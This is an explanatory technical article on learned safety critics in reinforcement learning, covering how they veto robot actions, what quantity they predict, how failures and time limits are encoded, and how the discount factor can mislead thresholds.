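# Choosing what a learned safety critic predicts in reinforcement learning

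## How a safety critic vetoes actions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical reward over time. Some trials do damage, as when a walking robot falls or a robot arm snaps the connector it is learning to insert. One way to reduce this damage is a safety critic, a learned function Q(s,a) that estimates, as a single number, the future danger of taking action a in situation s. A filter vetoes any action whose number exceeds a threshold, ε.

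The critic's prediction has to cover future steps because many actions cause harm only later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. Nothing is wrong at that moment, but the car may have too little road left to stop when the light turns red. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) points out that an ordinary classifier could learn to label single moments as safe or unsafe, but forecasting failure over many steps requires the same methods that reinforcement learning uses to forecast reward.

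### States, policies and values

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard model, the Markov decision process. A state describes the current situation, such as the position of a self-driving car, and an action is a choice available in that state. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may be random, assigning a probability to each action.

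A value function gives the expected total reward from a state onwards under a particular policy. A Q-function gives the expected total reward from taking a particular action a in that state and then following the policy. A filter needs the Q-function because it has to compare different actions in the same state. A Q-value depends on the policy assumed to follow the action, just as the danger of a turn of the wheel can depend on whether a careful or reckless driver takes over afterwards.

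The sum of rewards over an endless future could be infinite, so each reward shrinks by a factor γ, the discount, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.6 of its original value; with γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.005. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9. A safety critic usually has its own discount, which gives distant danger less weight.

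### Why repeated backups settle on one answer

Nobody can compute these totals by watching endless futures. The way round this is the Bellman backup, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which rebuilds each value from the estimates one step later:

new Q(s,a) = reward now + γ × average Q at the next step

The average runs over the possible next states and over the actions the policy might take there.

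For example, a delivery robot must go from the street to the hall to the door, where it earns a reward of 1 and the task ends. Suppose γ is 0.9 and we start with the wrong guess that all three places are worth 5. The first round of backups gives the door its correct value of 1, since nothing comes after it, and gives the hall and the street 4.5 each. The second round corrects the hall to 0.9 and lowers the street to 4.05. The third corrects the street to 0.81, and the fourth changes nothing. Values that a backup leaves unchanged are called a fixed point. Any starting guess would have led to the same three values.

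That chain is short and has an end. When behaviour can loop or continue forever, the discount γ makes the guesses converge. Suppose two sets of guesses differ by at most D in any state. The backup adds the same current reward to both, so the reward cancels when we compare them. The remaining difference is γ times an average of the old gaps, which can't exceed D, so the new gap is at most γD. A rule that always shrinks the gap in this way is called a contraction. It can have only one fixed point, because it would have to bring two different fixed points closer together while leaving both unchanged. After k rounds, the error is at most γ to the power k times the original error. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its size takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99.

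At γ = 1 this argument fails, because the gap need not shrink. This matters for safety because an ordinary probability of failure is undiscounted. Ascari and colleagues use a critic that predicts the probability that a whole run of actions, such as driving to the next intersection, finishes safely. They prove that if every run ends within N steps, undiscounted backups still reach a single fixed point after at most N rounds.

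These proofs assume exact backups on a complete table of states. The probabilities of a robot's next states are seldom known, so in practice the critic learns from recorded steps. Each update computes the right-hand side of the backup from one observed next state and moves the critic's current estimate part of the way towards that value. The critic is usually a neural network, which only approximates the fixed point, but the choice of backup still determines which fixed point it approximates.

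### The veto, step by step

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a safety filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy, and a scheme for switching between the task policy and the fallback. With a safety critic as the monitor, one step of operation goes like this:

1. The task policy, which aims at reward, proposes one or more actions.
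2. The critic scores each of them.
3. The filter drops every action that scores above ε.
4. The machine executes one of the survivors.
5. If there are no survivors, a fallback supplies the action.

When there are only a few possible actions, the filter can check them all. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated diabetes patients in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*. Every three minutes, their controller scores each available insulin dose for the risk of a violation in the near future. It then gives the dose with the best expected outcome among those at or below the risk threshold. If no dose passes, it gives the one with the lowest risk.

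A robot joint can move in infinitely many ways, so there the filter works from samples. Srinivasan and colleagues draw a fixed number of actions from the policy, discard the unsafe ones, and choose among the rest, preferring those the policy favoured. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes redrawing until an action passes. Its account of the implementation differs a little. The loop runs 100 times, and the agent takes the lowest-scoring action that passes, or the lowest-scoring action overall if none passes. Read literally, that rule picks the same action whatever the threshold ε is, so anyone reviewing such a system should check in the code that the threshold can change which action is executed.

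Both sampling methods fall back on the least dangerous action in the batch. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these actions typically steadied the robot but earned little further reward in that episode. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a second policy, the recovery policy, to bring the critic's score down. The task policy proposes a single action, and if that action scores too high, the recovery policy acts instead. If the data recorded only the replacement action, the task policy might keep proposing the same bad one, so Thananjeyan and colleagues record each outcome under the action that the task policy had proposed.

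*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) applies the recovery design to a physical robot arm that learns to plug in a USB connector. The recovery policy is trained on human demonstrations that start close to failure. The filter also rejects an action when the critic has too little evidence about it, even if the predicted risk is low. Across their tasks, Shithil and Liu counted 13.4 to 57.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than with earlier recovery-based methods.

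These checks do not guarantee safety. According to Wang and colleagues, a guarantee requires that the system starts inside a region the fallback can keep safe, that the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor, and that the fallback itself always passes. Even the least dangerous action in a bad batch may well score above ε, which breaks the last condition, and a learned monitor can be wrong. For that reason, Shithil and Liu state that they do not formally guarantee zero violations. *FAITH* (2026), which passes an action when its score is at or below zero, likewise treats the score as a practical estimate, not a certificate.

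A safety score can also be used to adjust the policy's probabilities instead of vetoing actions. Ascari and colleagues multiply the policy's probability for each action by the action's predicted chance of being safe, then rescale. If the policy gives two actions equal probability and their safety chances are 1 and 0.9, it ends up picking them about 53 and 47 per cent of the time. This makes the riskier action less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it only makes sense if the score is a probability.

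### What the number stands for

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold ε in a small experiment. A simulated agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits, either over a narrow bridge between them or by a long detour. Their critic estimates the chance of future failure. Over repeated trials, the agent consistently took the detour with ε = 0.05 and crossed the bridge with ε = 0.2. So the threshold controlled how much risk the agent took, and a user could tell in advance roughly what a setting meant.

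Other systems set ε on quite different scales. The cut-off of zero in *FAITH* can't mean a tolerated failure rate of zero in the same sense, because its critic doesn't output a probability. Bharadhwaj and colleagues recompute ε as training goes on: they take the failure rate they allow, subtract the rate they last observed, and multiply by 1 − γ. With 0.10 allowed, 0.04 observed and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0006. Whether such a number is strict or lax depends on the critic's prediction target, the quantity it would output if training had gone perfectly. Three targets are common:

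- The **probability of eventual failure** is the chance that the machine ever enters a failure state after taking the action.
- The **discounted expected cost** is the average total of all charges for violated constraints still to come, each shrunk by γ for every step of delay, and it is the quantity that a constrained Markov decision process keeps under a limit.
- The **worst future violation** is the largest margin by which the machine will break a constraint at any later step or, if it never breaks one, the closest it will come.

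*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint, including limits on the failure probability and on the expected cost. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines the worst-violation target.

The targets also need different signals from the environment. A failure probability needs only a failure flag I, which is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. An expected cost needs a cost c for each step that violates a constraint. The worst violation needs a margin h, which is positive when the constraint is violated and negative when it holds. For example, −0.5 might mean half a metre of clearance. (Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign, with positive for safe.) *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that cost-based critics typically use yes-or-no violation signals,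 while critics that predict the worst violation can make better use of continuous signals such as the distance to an obstacle.

### A robot with three options

A small example shows how the prediction targets differ. A robot is safe at step 0, and its task policy proposes three actions.

| Option | What happens | Violation margin h |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Fails at step 2 with probability 0.10; otherwise safe for ever | +1 at failure, −0.5 while safe |
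| Dead end | Safe up to step 49, then fails for certain at step 50 | −0.5 up to step 49, +1 at step 50 |
| Puddle | Violates a minor constraint at steps 1, 2 and 3; safe afterwards | +0.1 at steps 1 to 3, −0.5 afterwards |

Failure means the same thing for the shortcut and the dead end, say a fall down a stairwell. The puddle only wets the wheels.

The shortcut is safe nine times in ten, but when it fails, it fails almost immediately. The dead end causes no violation for 49 steps, but once the robot enters it, a fall is unavoidable. The puddle never leads to a fall, but it is the only option certain to break a rule on the next step. Which of the three should the filter veto, and is there a value of ε that vetoes it and allows the other two?

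## Defining failure, and what happens after it

A designer has to decide which events count as failure, and what to assume happens afterwards, before the critic can score any of the robot's three options. Papers often cover both choices in a line or two of the problem setup, but the assumption about what happens after failure can by itself change a score by a factor of 100.

### What the environment reports

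A failure flag needs only a detector for the event. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that it is easier to notice that a robot has fallen or dropped an object than to specify in advance the conditions that lead to these failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose flags because they are easier to supply than graded costs. In one of their simulated tasks, the flag is set when any block tips by 15 degrees or more. For a physical surgical robot, they trained a neural network to recognise collisions from the robot's own readings. A learned detector like this makes mistakes, which carry over into the critic's predictions.

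A cost also records how bad each violation is and how many steps it lasts. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) derives a flag from a cost, setting it to 1 whenever the cost is above zero. The critic predicts only the first such event, so a graze counts as much as a crash and a second collision adds nothing. For that reason, the method also keeps the original costs and uses their total per episode to set how heavily predicted danger counts against the policy.

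A signed margin changes before anything has gone wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, define one for a walking humanoid from two measurements, the height of its body and its tilt away from upright:

height part = (0.2 m − height) / 0.45 m

tilt part = (tilt − 45°) / 45°

The margin h is the larger of the height and tilt parts. A robot standing upright at its normal height of 0.65 m has h = −1. If it leans by 36° at the same height, h rises to −0.2, and at 54° it is +0.2. Dividing the height part by 0.45 m and the tilt part by 45° puts them on a common scale and keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. Adding a constant would move that boundary.

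The same robot also has to avoid balls thrown by the experimenters. The margin rises from −1 to 0 as the ball approaches from twice a chosen minimum distance to that minimum, stays at 0 until the ball hits, and then jumps to 1. It therefore gives early warning only within a fairly narrow range of distances. It is also the same for an approaching ball as for one flying away, so the critic has to learn the difference from what happens next.

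| Signal | Walking robot | Obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Flag I | 1 if the torso touches the ground | 1 if anything hits the robot |
| Cost c | Number of body parts pressing on the ground, at each step | Force of the contact, at each step |
| Margin h | Tilt beyond 45°, as a fraction of 45° | Shortfall from the required clearance |

None of these signals marks a doomed state, one that is not yet a failure but from which no behaviour avoids failure. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles per hour, whose collision flag is still 0 because it hasn't hit anything yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) deliberately leaves the critic to find such states, because listing them would require the engineer to know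 how the machine moves. It does assume that failure follows fairly soon after a doomed state, as does *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023). The dead end in our example, where the robot rolls on safely for 49 steps, fits that assumption poorly.

### Three ways to code the same fall

Suppose the robot falls down the stairwell. The table compares three ways to encode the rest of the run. All three use γ = 0.99 and apply the first penalty on the step where the robot fails.

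| After the fall | Value at the fall | Dead end | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends with cost 1 | 1 | 0.605 | 0.098 |
| Episode continues with no further cost | 1 | 0.605 | 0.098 |
| Episode continues with cost 1 at every later step | 100 | 60.5 | 9.8 |

The first two codings agree because nothing after the fall adds to the total. The dead end scores 0.99⁵⁰, and the shortcut scores 0.10 × 0.99². If each step after the fall also adds 1, the discounted total from the fall onward is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Every earlier score is then multiplied by 100.

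Srinivasan et al. and Thananjeyan et al. both end the episode at the first failure. Thananjeyan et al. note that this is equivalent to moving the robot into a state that it never leaves and that violates no constraint. Under this convention, called absorbing failure, nothing after the first failure counts. The critic then predicts the first-hit value, which is the average of γ^τ, where τ is the step of the first failure, with runs that never fail counted as 0.

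Continuing without further cost requires counting each failure only once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does this by splitting failure into two states. When a two-legged robot falls, it enters a state with a cost of 1, then moves to a fictitious state with no cost and stays there. *Assured RL* (2020) similarly counts the damage once, on the step into failure. A real sensor does not distinguish that step from later ones. If the flag means "body below 0.2 m", it stays at 1 for as long as the robot lies on the floor. A designer who keeps recording after the fall then applies a cost at every step, perhaps without noticing.

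Thomas and colleagues deliberately penalize every step after failure. They put the penalty into the task reward, so it has to outweigh anything the robot could earn before it fails. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and at most 10 steps to failure, their formula requires a penalty of more than about 0.11 per step. If failure can take 50 steps, as in the dead end, the penalty must exceed about 0.65. Their simulator still stops the episode when the robot falls, but the backup uses the value of an endless penalty from that point on. A recording that ends at failure therefore doesn't show that the penalties end there, and neither does calling the failure state "absorbing", since their unsafe states are absorbing too.

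The choice of coding matters once somebody sets a threshold. At ε = 0.1, the first two codings allow the shortcut and veto the dead end. If failure is counted at every step, the same ε vetoes both. It also vetoes any action with a 1 in 500 chance of a fall on the next step, since such an action scores about 0.2. Raising ε to 10 restores the original decisions, but only for this γ, because at γ = 0.999 a fall scores 1,000. The network's output range must also fit the coding. Thananjeyan and colleagues restrict their critic's output to between 0 and 1, so it could not represent 60.5.

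### When a violation is not the end

Treating failure as absorbing suits a fall down a stairwell. Thananjeyan and colleagues defend it by arguing that damage can force the operator to halt the robot. The convention is misleading for the puddle. If wet wheels raise the same failure flag as a fall, the first failure comes at step 1 and the puddle scores 0.99. The dead end scores only 0.605, so any threshold that rules it out also rules out the puddle. Because the prediction stops at the first wet step, a puddle with a stairwell just behind it would also score 0.99.

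The same puddle gets a different score if the designer codes it differently. With a cost of 1 per wet step, it scores 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 2.94, which isn't a probability. If the cost is the size of the violation, 0.1 per step, it scores 0.29, between the shortcut and the dead end. If the designer leaves wet wheels out of the definition of failure, it scores 0.

Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the expected number of steps flagged as violations, without discounting, is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Keeping the expected number below 0.1 therefore keeps the probability below 0.1. This limit may be much stricter than intended when violations come in runs, as in the puddle, where the expected number is 3 and the probability is 1.

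For our robot, it is sensible to use the flag only for falls and give wet wheels a separate cost. Simsir and colleagues similarly keep a total cost alongside their prediction of the first event.

Margins raise a different problem. If the recording stops as soon as the margin turns positive, a critic for the worst future violation learns that a violation occurs but not how severe it becomes. In the humanoid example, the height part of the margin is just above 0 when the fall crosses the 0.2 m line, and approaches 0.44 only if the recording continues until the body is on the floor. Recording the same margin repeatedly does no harm here, because it doesn't change the maximum.

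### Time limits that look like safe endings

Training runs usually stop after a fixed number of steps so that the robot can start again somewhere else. The software often marks this stop as a real ending, so the backup counts everything afterwards as zero. A reward critic then undervalues the last state because future reward is missing, and a safety critic underestimates the state's risk because any later failure is missing too.

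Suppose every run stops after 40 steps. A robot that enters the dead end at step 0 has not yet fallen when the run stops, so a backup that treats the stop as a safe ending gives the dead end a score of 0. The correct backup uses the critic's own estimate for the state reached at step 40. The fall is then 10 steps away, so that estimate should be 0.904, and discounting it over the first 40 steps gives 0.605 again. This works only if some other runs start closer to the fall and record it.

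Even rare mistakes of this kind compound. If one in a hundred recorded steps at each place along the dead end is a time-out coded as a safe ending, each backup loses 1 per cent of the danger it should pass on, and over 49 steps the score drops from 0.605 to about 0.37.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of time limit. If the limit exists only to vary the training data, the backup should continue past it. The same applies to any other stop the environment did not cause, such as an operator halting the robot just before a collision. If the task itself ends at the limit, the critic's input should include the time remaining. A robot in the dead end is safe if it loses power in 40 steps but will fail if it has 60 steps left. A critic that doesn't receive the time remaining has to average the two outcomes.

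Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper to maximise its distance over 300 steps. It learned to throw itself forward at the end, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A failure flag that stops at the time limit would record no failure. When they continued the backup past the limit, a hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

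*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that continuing the backup at time-outs greatly lowered the critic's error on legged robots and raised total reward by about 10 to 20 per cent. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements, and notes that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented. Both results concern reward critics, so they confirm that the error matters in practice but don't measure how many dangerous actions it would let through.

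Missing data after the time limit can also distort the labels used to judge a critic. Chen, Li and colleagues assume that a humanoid still safe at the end of a recording stays safe indefinitely, and acknowledge that this assumption can bias their labels.

### Which state carries the flag

A transition is one recorded step: a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The flag can describe either state, which gives two versions of the backup for absorbing failure:

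flag on the current state: Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × average Q(s′,a′)

flag on the next state: Q(s,a) = average of [I(s′) + (1 − I(s′)) × γ × Q(s′,a′)]

Srinivasan et al. and Thananjeyan et al. use the first version, as does the table of falls above. Bharadhwaj et al. use the second, which checks the flag on the next state and ends the episode there. For any state that has not failed, the score in the first version is γ times the score in the second. For example, an action that is certain to cause failure on the next step scores γ in the first version and 1 in the second.

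At γ = 0.99 this hardly matters, since the dead end's value rises only from 0.605 to 0.611. But safety critics sometimes use much smaller discounts, as when Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.15 for a maze task. With those settings, an action that risks only an immediate collision passes if the chance of collision is at most 30 per cent when the flag is on the current state, or 15 per cent when it is on the next state. Copying the settings into code that uses the other version therefore halves or doubles the risk that the filter accepts. Without discounting, as in *Assured RL*, the two versions agree.

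A worse mistake can remove the failures from the data. If the program resets the robot the moment it fails, no recorded step begins in the failure state. A backup that reads I(s) then never receives a 1, and the critic can learn to predict zero everywhere. The published pseudocode of Srinivasan and colleagues replaces a failure state with a new starting state as soon as the failure flag is set, while their formula reads the flag on the current state. Anyone reimplementing the method has to make sure the failure enters the critic's data, either as a final entry or through the flag on the next state.

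### Checklist before choosing a backup

1. List the events that count as failure. Give violations that the machine can recover from their own signal.
2. Choose a flag, a cost or a margin, and write down its units, its sign and, for a margin, what zero means.
3. Decide whether anything after the first failure counts and, if it does, how much and for how long.
4. Check whether the detector keeps firing while the machine lies where it fell.
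5. For every way a recording can stop (failure, success, time limit, operator), state the value that the backup uses for what comes next.
6. If the time limit is part of the task, add the time remaining to the critic's input.
7. State whether the flag describes the current or the next state, then find a recorded failure in the data and confirm that its 1 reaches the backup.

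## Predicting the probability of eventual failure

The most natural output for a safety critic is the probability that the machine ever fails. If only falls count as failures, this probability is 0.10 for our robot's shortcut, 1 for the dead end and 0 for the puddle. Any threshold from 0.10 to just below 1 then vetoes the dead end and allows the other two, as we wanted. Getting a critic to learn these probabilities is the hard part.

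### A backup with too many answers

In a failure state, the probability of failure is 1. In any other state, failure can only come later, so its probability is the average of the probabilities one step on:

Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × average Q(s′,a′)

The average is over the possible next states and the actions of the evaluated policy, which the critic assumes the robot will follow. In the dead end, the backup copies the 1 at step 50 back to step 0 unchanged. On the shortcut, it gives 0.1 plus 0.9 times the robot's value after getting through safely.

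The backup may not determine that last value. Suppose that after the shortcut the robot patrols between two rooms, A and B, forever. Neither room raises the flag, so the backup requires only that Q(A) = Q(B). Zero satisfies this, but so do 0.5 and 1. If both values start at 0.5, they stay there, and the shortcut scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55 instead of 0.10.

Safe loops like this are common, because a machine that never fails stays in safe states indefinitely. The undiscounted critic of Ascari and colleagues avoids the problem because its runs always end, and the value at the end is known.

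The true probability is the smallest non-negative solution. If we start with every estimate at zero and apply the backup repeatedly, the first round gives 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere. The second gives the probability of failing within one step, the third within two steps, and so on, so the estimates rise towards the probability of ever failing. Any other non-negative solution is at or above the initial estimates of zero. The backup leaves that solution unchanged and never turns larger inputs into smaller outputs, so the solution stays at or above the estimates in every round, and therefore at or above their limit.

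With a complete table and exact backups, a designer can get the right answer by starting from zero. A neural network doesn't guarantee this, because its initial estimates are arbitrary and an update for one state also changes the estimates for similar states. If such a change raises the estimates for the patrol rooms to 0.2, the backup won't lower them again.

### Allowing only yes or no

Castellano and colleagues keep the backup undiscounted and restrict the possible answers. Their critic b(s,a) takes only the values 0 and 1. They assume that the state and action fully determine the next state, and that the best available action always follows:

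b(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × smallest b(s′,a′)

An action gets a 1 if the machine has already failed or if every action in the next state gets a 1. This rule, the binary Bellman operator, is not a contraction and can have many fixed points. Castellano and colleagues prove what form these fixed points take.

One spurious fixed point assigns 1 to everything. It is consistent because each 1 follows from the 1s at the next state. For any other fixed point, the theorem concerns the set of states that have at least one action with a 0. It shows that a machine that sticks to those actions stays in this set and never fails, and that no state outside the set can reach it. A fixed point can therefore label a safe region as doomed, but it can't label a doomed state as safe. For instance, it might label both patrol rooms as doomed if the robot can't drive from them to a place with a 0.

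Known-safe data rules out the spurious answer of 1 everywhere. The designer picks some state-action pairs that are certainly safe, such as a pendulum balanced almost upright, and fixes their labels at 0. By the theorem, every state that can safely reach one of these examples must also have an action with a value of 0.

A neural network classifier learns the labels. The program computes labels for the recorded steps with the backup, trains the network until it reproduces them all, and then recomputes the labels with the updated network. It repeats this until the new labels match the network's predictions. Castellano and colleagues found that the known-safe examples helped keep the network from predicting 1 everywhere.

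On a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, the method failed less often during training than an earlier critic that predicts the worst violation with a discount of 0.9999. Almost all of the method's test episodes were safe. The earlier critic matched this only at strict thresholds, which left it fewer actions to choose from.

This is one small system without noise, and a yes-or-no critic can't express degrees of risk. Castellano and colleagues say an output of 1 means that unavoidable failure has some positive probability. On that reading, the critic outputs 1 for both the shortcut, with its 10 per cent risk, and the dead end, so no threshold can separate them.

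### Failing before a random clock rings

The usual remedy is to multiply the next value by the safety discount γ, which gives the previous section's backup with the flag on the current state:

Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × average Q(s′,a′)

In the patrol, Q(A) = γQ(B) and Q(B) = γQ(A), so Q(A) = γ²Q(A), which holds only if Q(A) = 0. The contraction argument from the first section now applies to every state, so the backup has a single fixed point.

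To find it, replace the next value with its own backup, then do the same for the value after that, and so on. With τ as the step of the first failure, this gives:

Q(s,a) = P(τ = 0) + γ P(τ = 1) + γ² P(τ = 2) + …

This is the first-hit value from the previous section, the average of γ^τ. Simsir and colleagues prove that it is the only bounded fixed point, even when some episodes end for other reasons before any failure. They note that a low value can mean either that failure is unlikely or that it is far away.

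The first-hit value is the probability that the machine fails before a clock rings, where the clock rings with probability 1 − γ between one step and the next. The probability that the clock hasn't rung after τ steps is γ^τ. The clock runs for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is the effective horizon from the first section. At γ = 0.99 that average is 100 steps, but half the time the clock has rung by step 69. A failure after the clock rings doesn't count, so the first-hit value can never exceed the true probability of eventual failure, and it may be far below it.

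### How far ahead a threshold protects

If an action passes at threshold ε, what does that imply about the next H steps? Every failure within H steps adds at least γ^H to the average, so the score is at least γ^H times the probability of failing within H steps. Dividing by γ^H gives

P(failure within H steps) ≤ ε / γ^H

This assumes an exact critic, and that the machine really follows the evaluated policy afterwards. The table shows the bound for ε = 0.1.

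| Steps ahead (H) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 100 | no limit | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 200 | no limit | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Last step with any limit | 21 | 229 | 2,301 |

Once ε/γ^H exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative, since no probability is greater than 1. No tighter bound is possible there, because an action that leads to certain failure can still pass. At γ = 0.99, for example, an action that leads to certain failure at step 230 scores just under 0.1, so it passes a threshold of 0.1. For the same reason, no threshold above zero protects against failure at every distance. Castellano and colleagues object to discounted critics in general on these grounds, arguing that the approximation doesn't preserve the ability to avoid failure for ever.

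A designer can also use the bound to calculate ε from an acceptable risk. To keep the chance of failure within 50 steps below 5 per cent, ε must be 0.05 × γ⁵⁰, which is 0.030 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.00026 at γ = 0.9. A neural network will have difficulty distinguishing 0.00026 from zero. Even a perfect critic with that threshold would veto any action with more than about a 0.03 per cent chance of failure on the next step, which is far stricter than the designer intended. To keep the limit on immediate risk within about 10 per cent of the limit on risk 50 steps away, γ must be at least 0.998.

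The bound also covers only one stretch of H steps, and a machine can pass the filter on every step and still fail sooner or later. Suppose the chance of a fall is the same small number p at each step. The score is then constant, and solving the backup for p gives

p = ε(1 − γ) / (γ(1 − ε))

when the score sits exactly at ε. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, p is about 1 in 890. The filter never intervenes, yet after 1,000 steps the robot has fallen with a probability of about two in three.

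### When the discount reverses the order

Discounting can also rank the options wrongly. Here are the first-hit values for our robot, with only falls flagged:

| Option | No discount | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Dead end | 1 | 0.605 | 0.077 | 0.005 |
| Puddle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the filter vetoes the shortcut, which is safe nine times in ten, and lets the robot enter the dead end, where a fall is certain. Changing ε doesn't help, because below γ ≈ 0.953 the dead end scores lower than the shortcut, so any threshold that vetoes the dead end also vetoes the shortcut.

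At γ = 0.9, the critic's score for the dead end first passes 0.05 at step 22, 28 steps before the fall. Only the decision at step 0 could have saved the robot, so the filter now vetoes every action and the fallback takes over in a state where nothing can prevent the fall.

So γ has to suit the longest delay between the last chance to avoid a failure and the failure itself. A car that can brake within two seconds needs a much shorter prediction horizon than our robot in the dead end. If a designer knows that the longest delay is D steps, they can choose γ so that a failure certain to happen in D steps gets a score, γ^D, above ε. For the dead end at ε = 0.1, γ must be above about 0.955.

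### SQRL and the "true probability"

Srinivasan and colleagues brought the first-hit backup to deep reinforcement learning in 2020 with safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL). In pre-training, the agent practises a simpler task in a setting where failures are tolerable, and the critic learns from them. The agent then moves to a harder task, where the critic blocks dangerous actions while the policy continues to learn. Srinivasan and colleagues explain the discount as a way to limit how far back in time the failure signal travels.

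The paper's main lemma is that a policy that takes only actions scoring below ε has a discounted probability of future failure of at most ε. This bounds the chance of failing before a random stopping time set by the discount factor, so the chance of ever failing can be higher than ε.

The proof assumes an exact critic, pre-training data that cover everything the agent meets later, and some chance of staying safe from every safe state. It also makes the very strong assumption that an action's chance of leading straight into a failure state is either zero or greater than ε. If that chance were always either zero or greater than ε/γ, every action that could fail on the next step would score above ε, and the filter would veto it. The policy would then never fail, as long as some action passed in every state. Under the paper's slightly weaker assumption, some actions that could fail immediately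 can still pass. At γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, an action with a 12 per cent chance of immediate failure and no later risk scores 0.084 and passes. Srinivasan and colleagues state that their experiments don't rely on these assumptions.

They ran three simulated experiments:

- In the navigation task with the lava pits, the agent fell in about 1 per cent of the time while learning.
- A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time, while a learner without a safety critic fell about three times as often.
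- A five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, although the learner without a critic did the task better.

The critic clearly reduced failures, but the paper's claim that it estimates the "true probability" that the policy will fail is inconsistent with the paper's settings. The appendix gives a default safety discount of 0.7, or 0.65 for the navigation task, and a default threshold of 0.1. At γ = 0.7, the critic effectively looks ahead a little over three steps on average. A certain failure scores 0.12 if it is six steps away, 0.08 at seven steps and 0.0008 at twenty. With these defaults, the filter could therefore pass an action that makes the four-legged robot certain to fall, provided the fall is at least seven steps away, and the robot's episodes last up to 500 steps.

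The low fall rates don't show that a score of 0.1 means a 10 per cent failure rate. By the formula for constant risk, a robot that always scored exactly 0.1 at γ = 0.7 could have a 4.8 per cent chance of falling on every step, and would almost certainly fall long before step 500. The measured rate was much lower, presumably because most actions scored well below the threshold and a legged robot can often still recover a few steps before it would fall. If so, a short-sighted critic would be useful for this robot.

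The same arithmetic applies to the bridge experiment from the first section, in which the agent took the detour at ε = 0.05 and the bridge at ε = 0.2. At γ = 0.65, a threshold of 0.05 blocks actions that lead to an inevitable fall up to six steps ahead, while a threshold of 0.2 blocks them only up to three steps ahead. Raising ε therefore made the agent both tolerate more risk and look less far ahead, and we can't separate the two effects from this experiment.

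Srinivasan and colleagues tune ε and γ separately for each task. They do this during pre-training, because trying out values on the final task would be unsafe. This is a sensible way to use a score that has no fixed meaning, as long as anyone who changes γ also retunes ε.

### Counting only the next H steps

If the real question is whether the machine will fail soon, the critic can answer it directly. Write Q_H for the probability of failing within H steps. It obeys the undiscounted backup, except that each step uses up one step of the horizon:

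Q_H(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × average Q_{H−1}(s′,a′), with Q_0(s,a) = I(s)

The patrol is not a problem here, because both rooms get the value 0 from Q_0. The calculation is complete after H rounds, but the critic has to learn a separate value for every remaining horizon, for example by taking the number of steps left as an extra input.

Direct labelling avoids the backup. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) record runs of a simulated four-legged robot. They label each recorded state "safe" if the robot stayed up for the next H steps and "unsafe" otherwise, then train a classifier to predict the label. Their filter shifts the proposed action just far enough to stop the predicted safety from dropping too fast, rather than vetoing the action.

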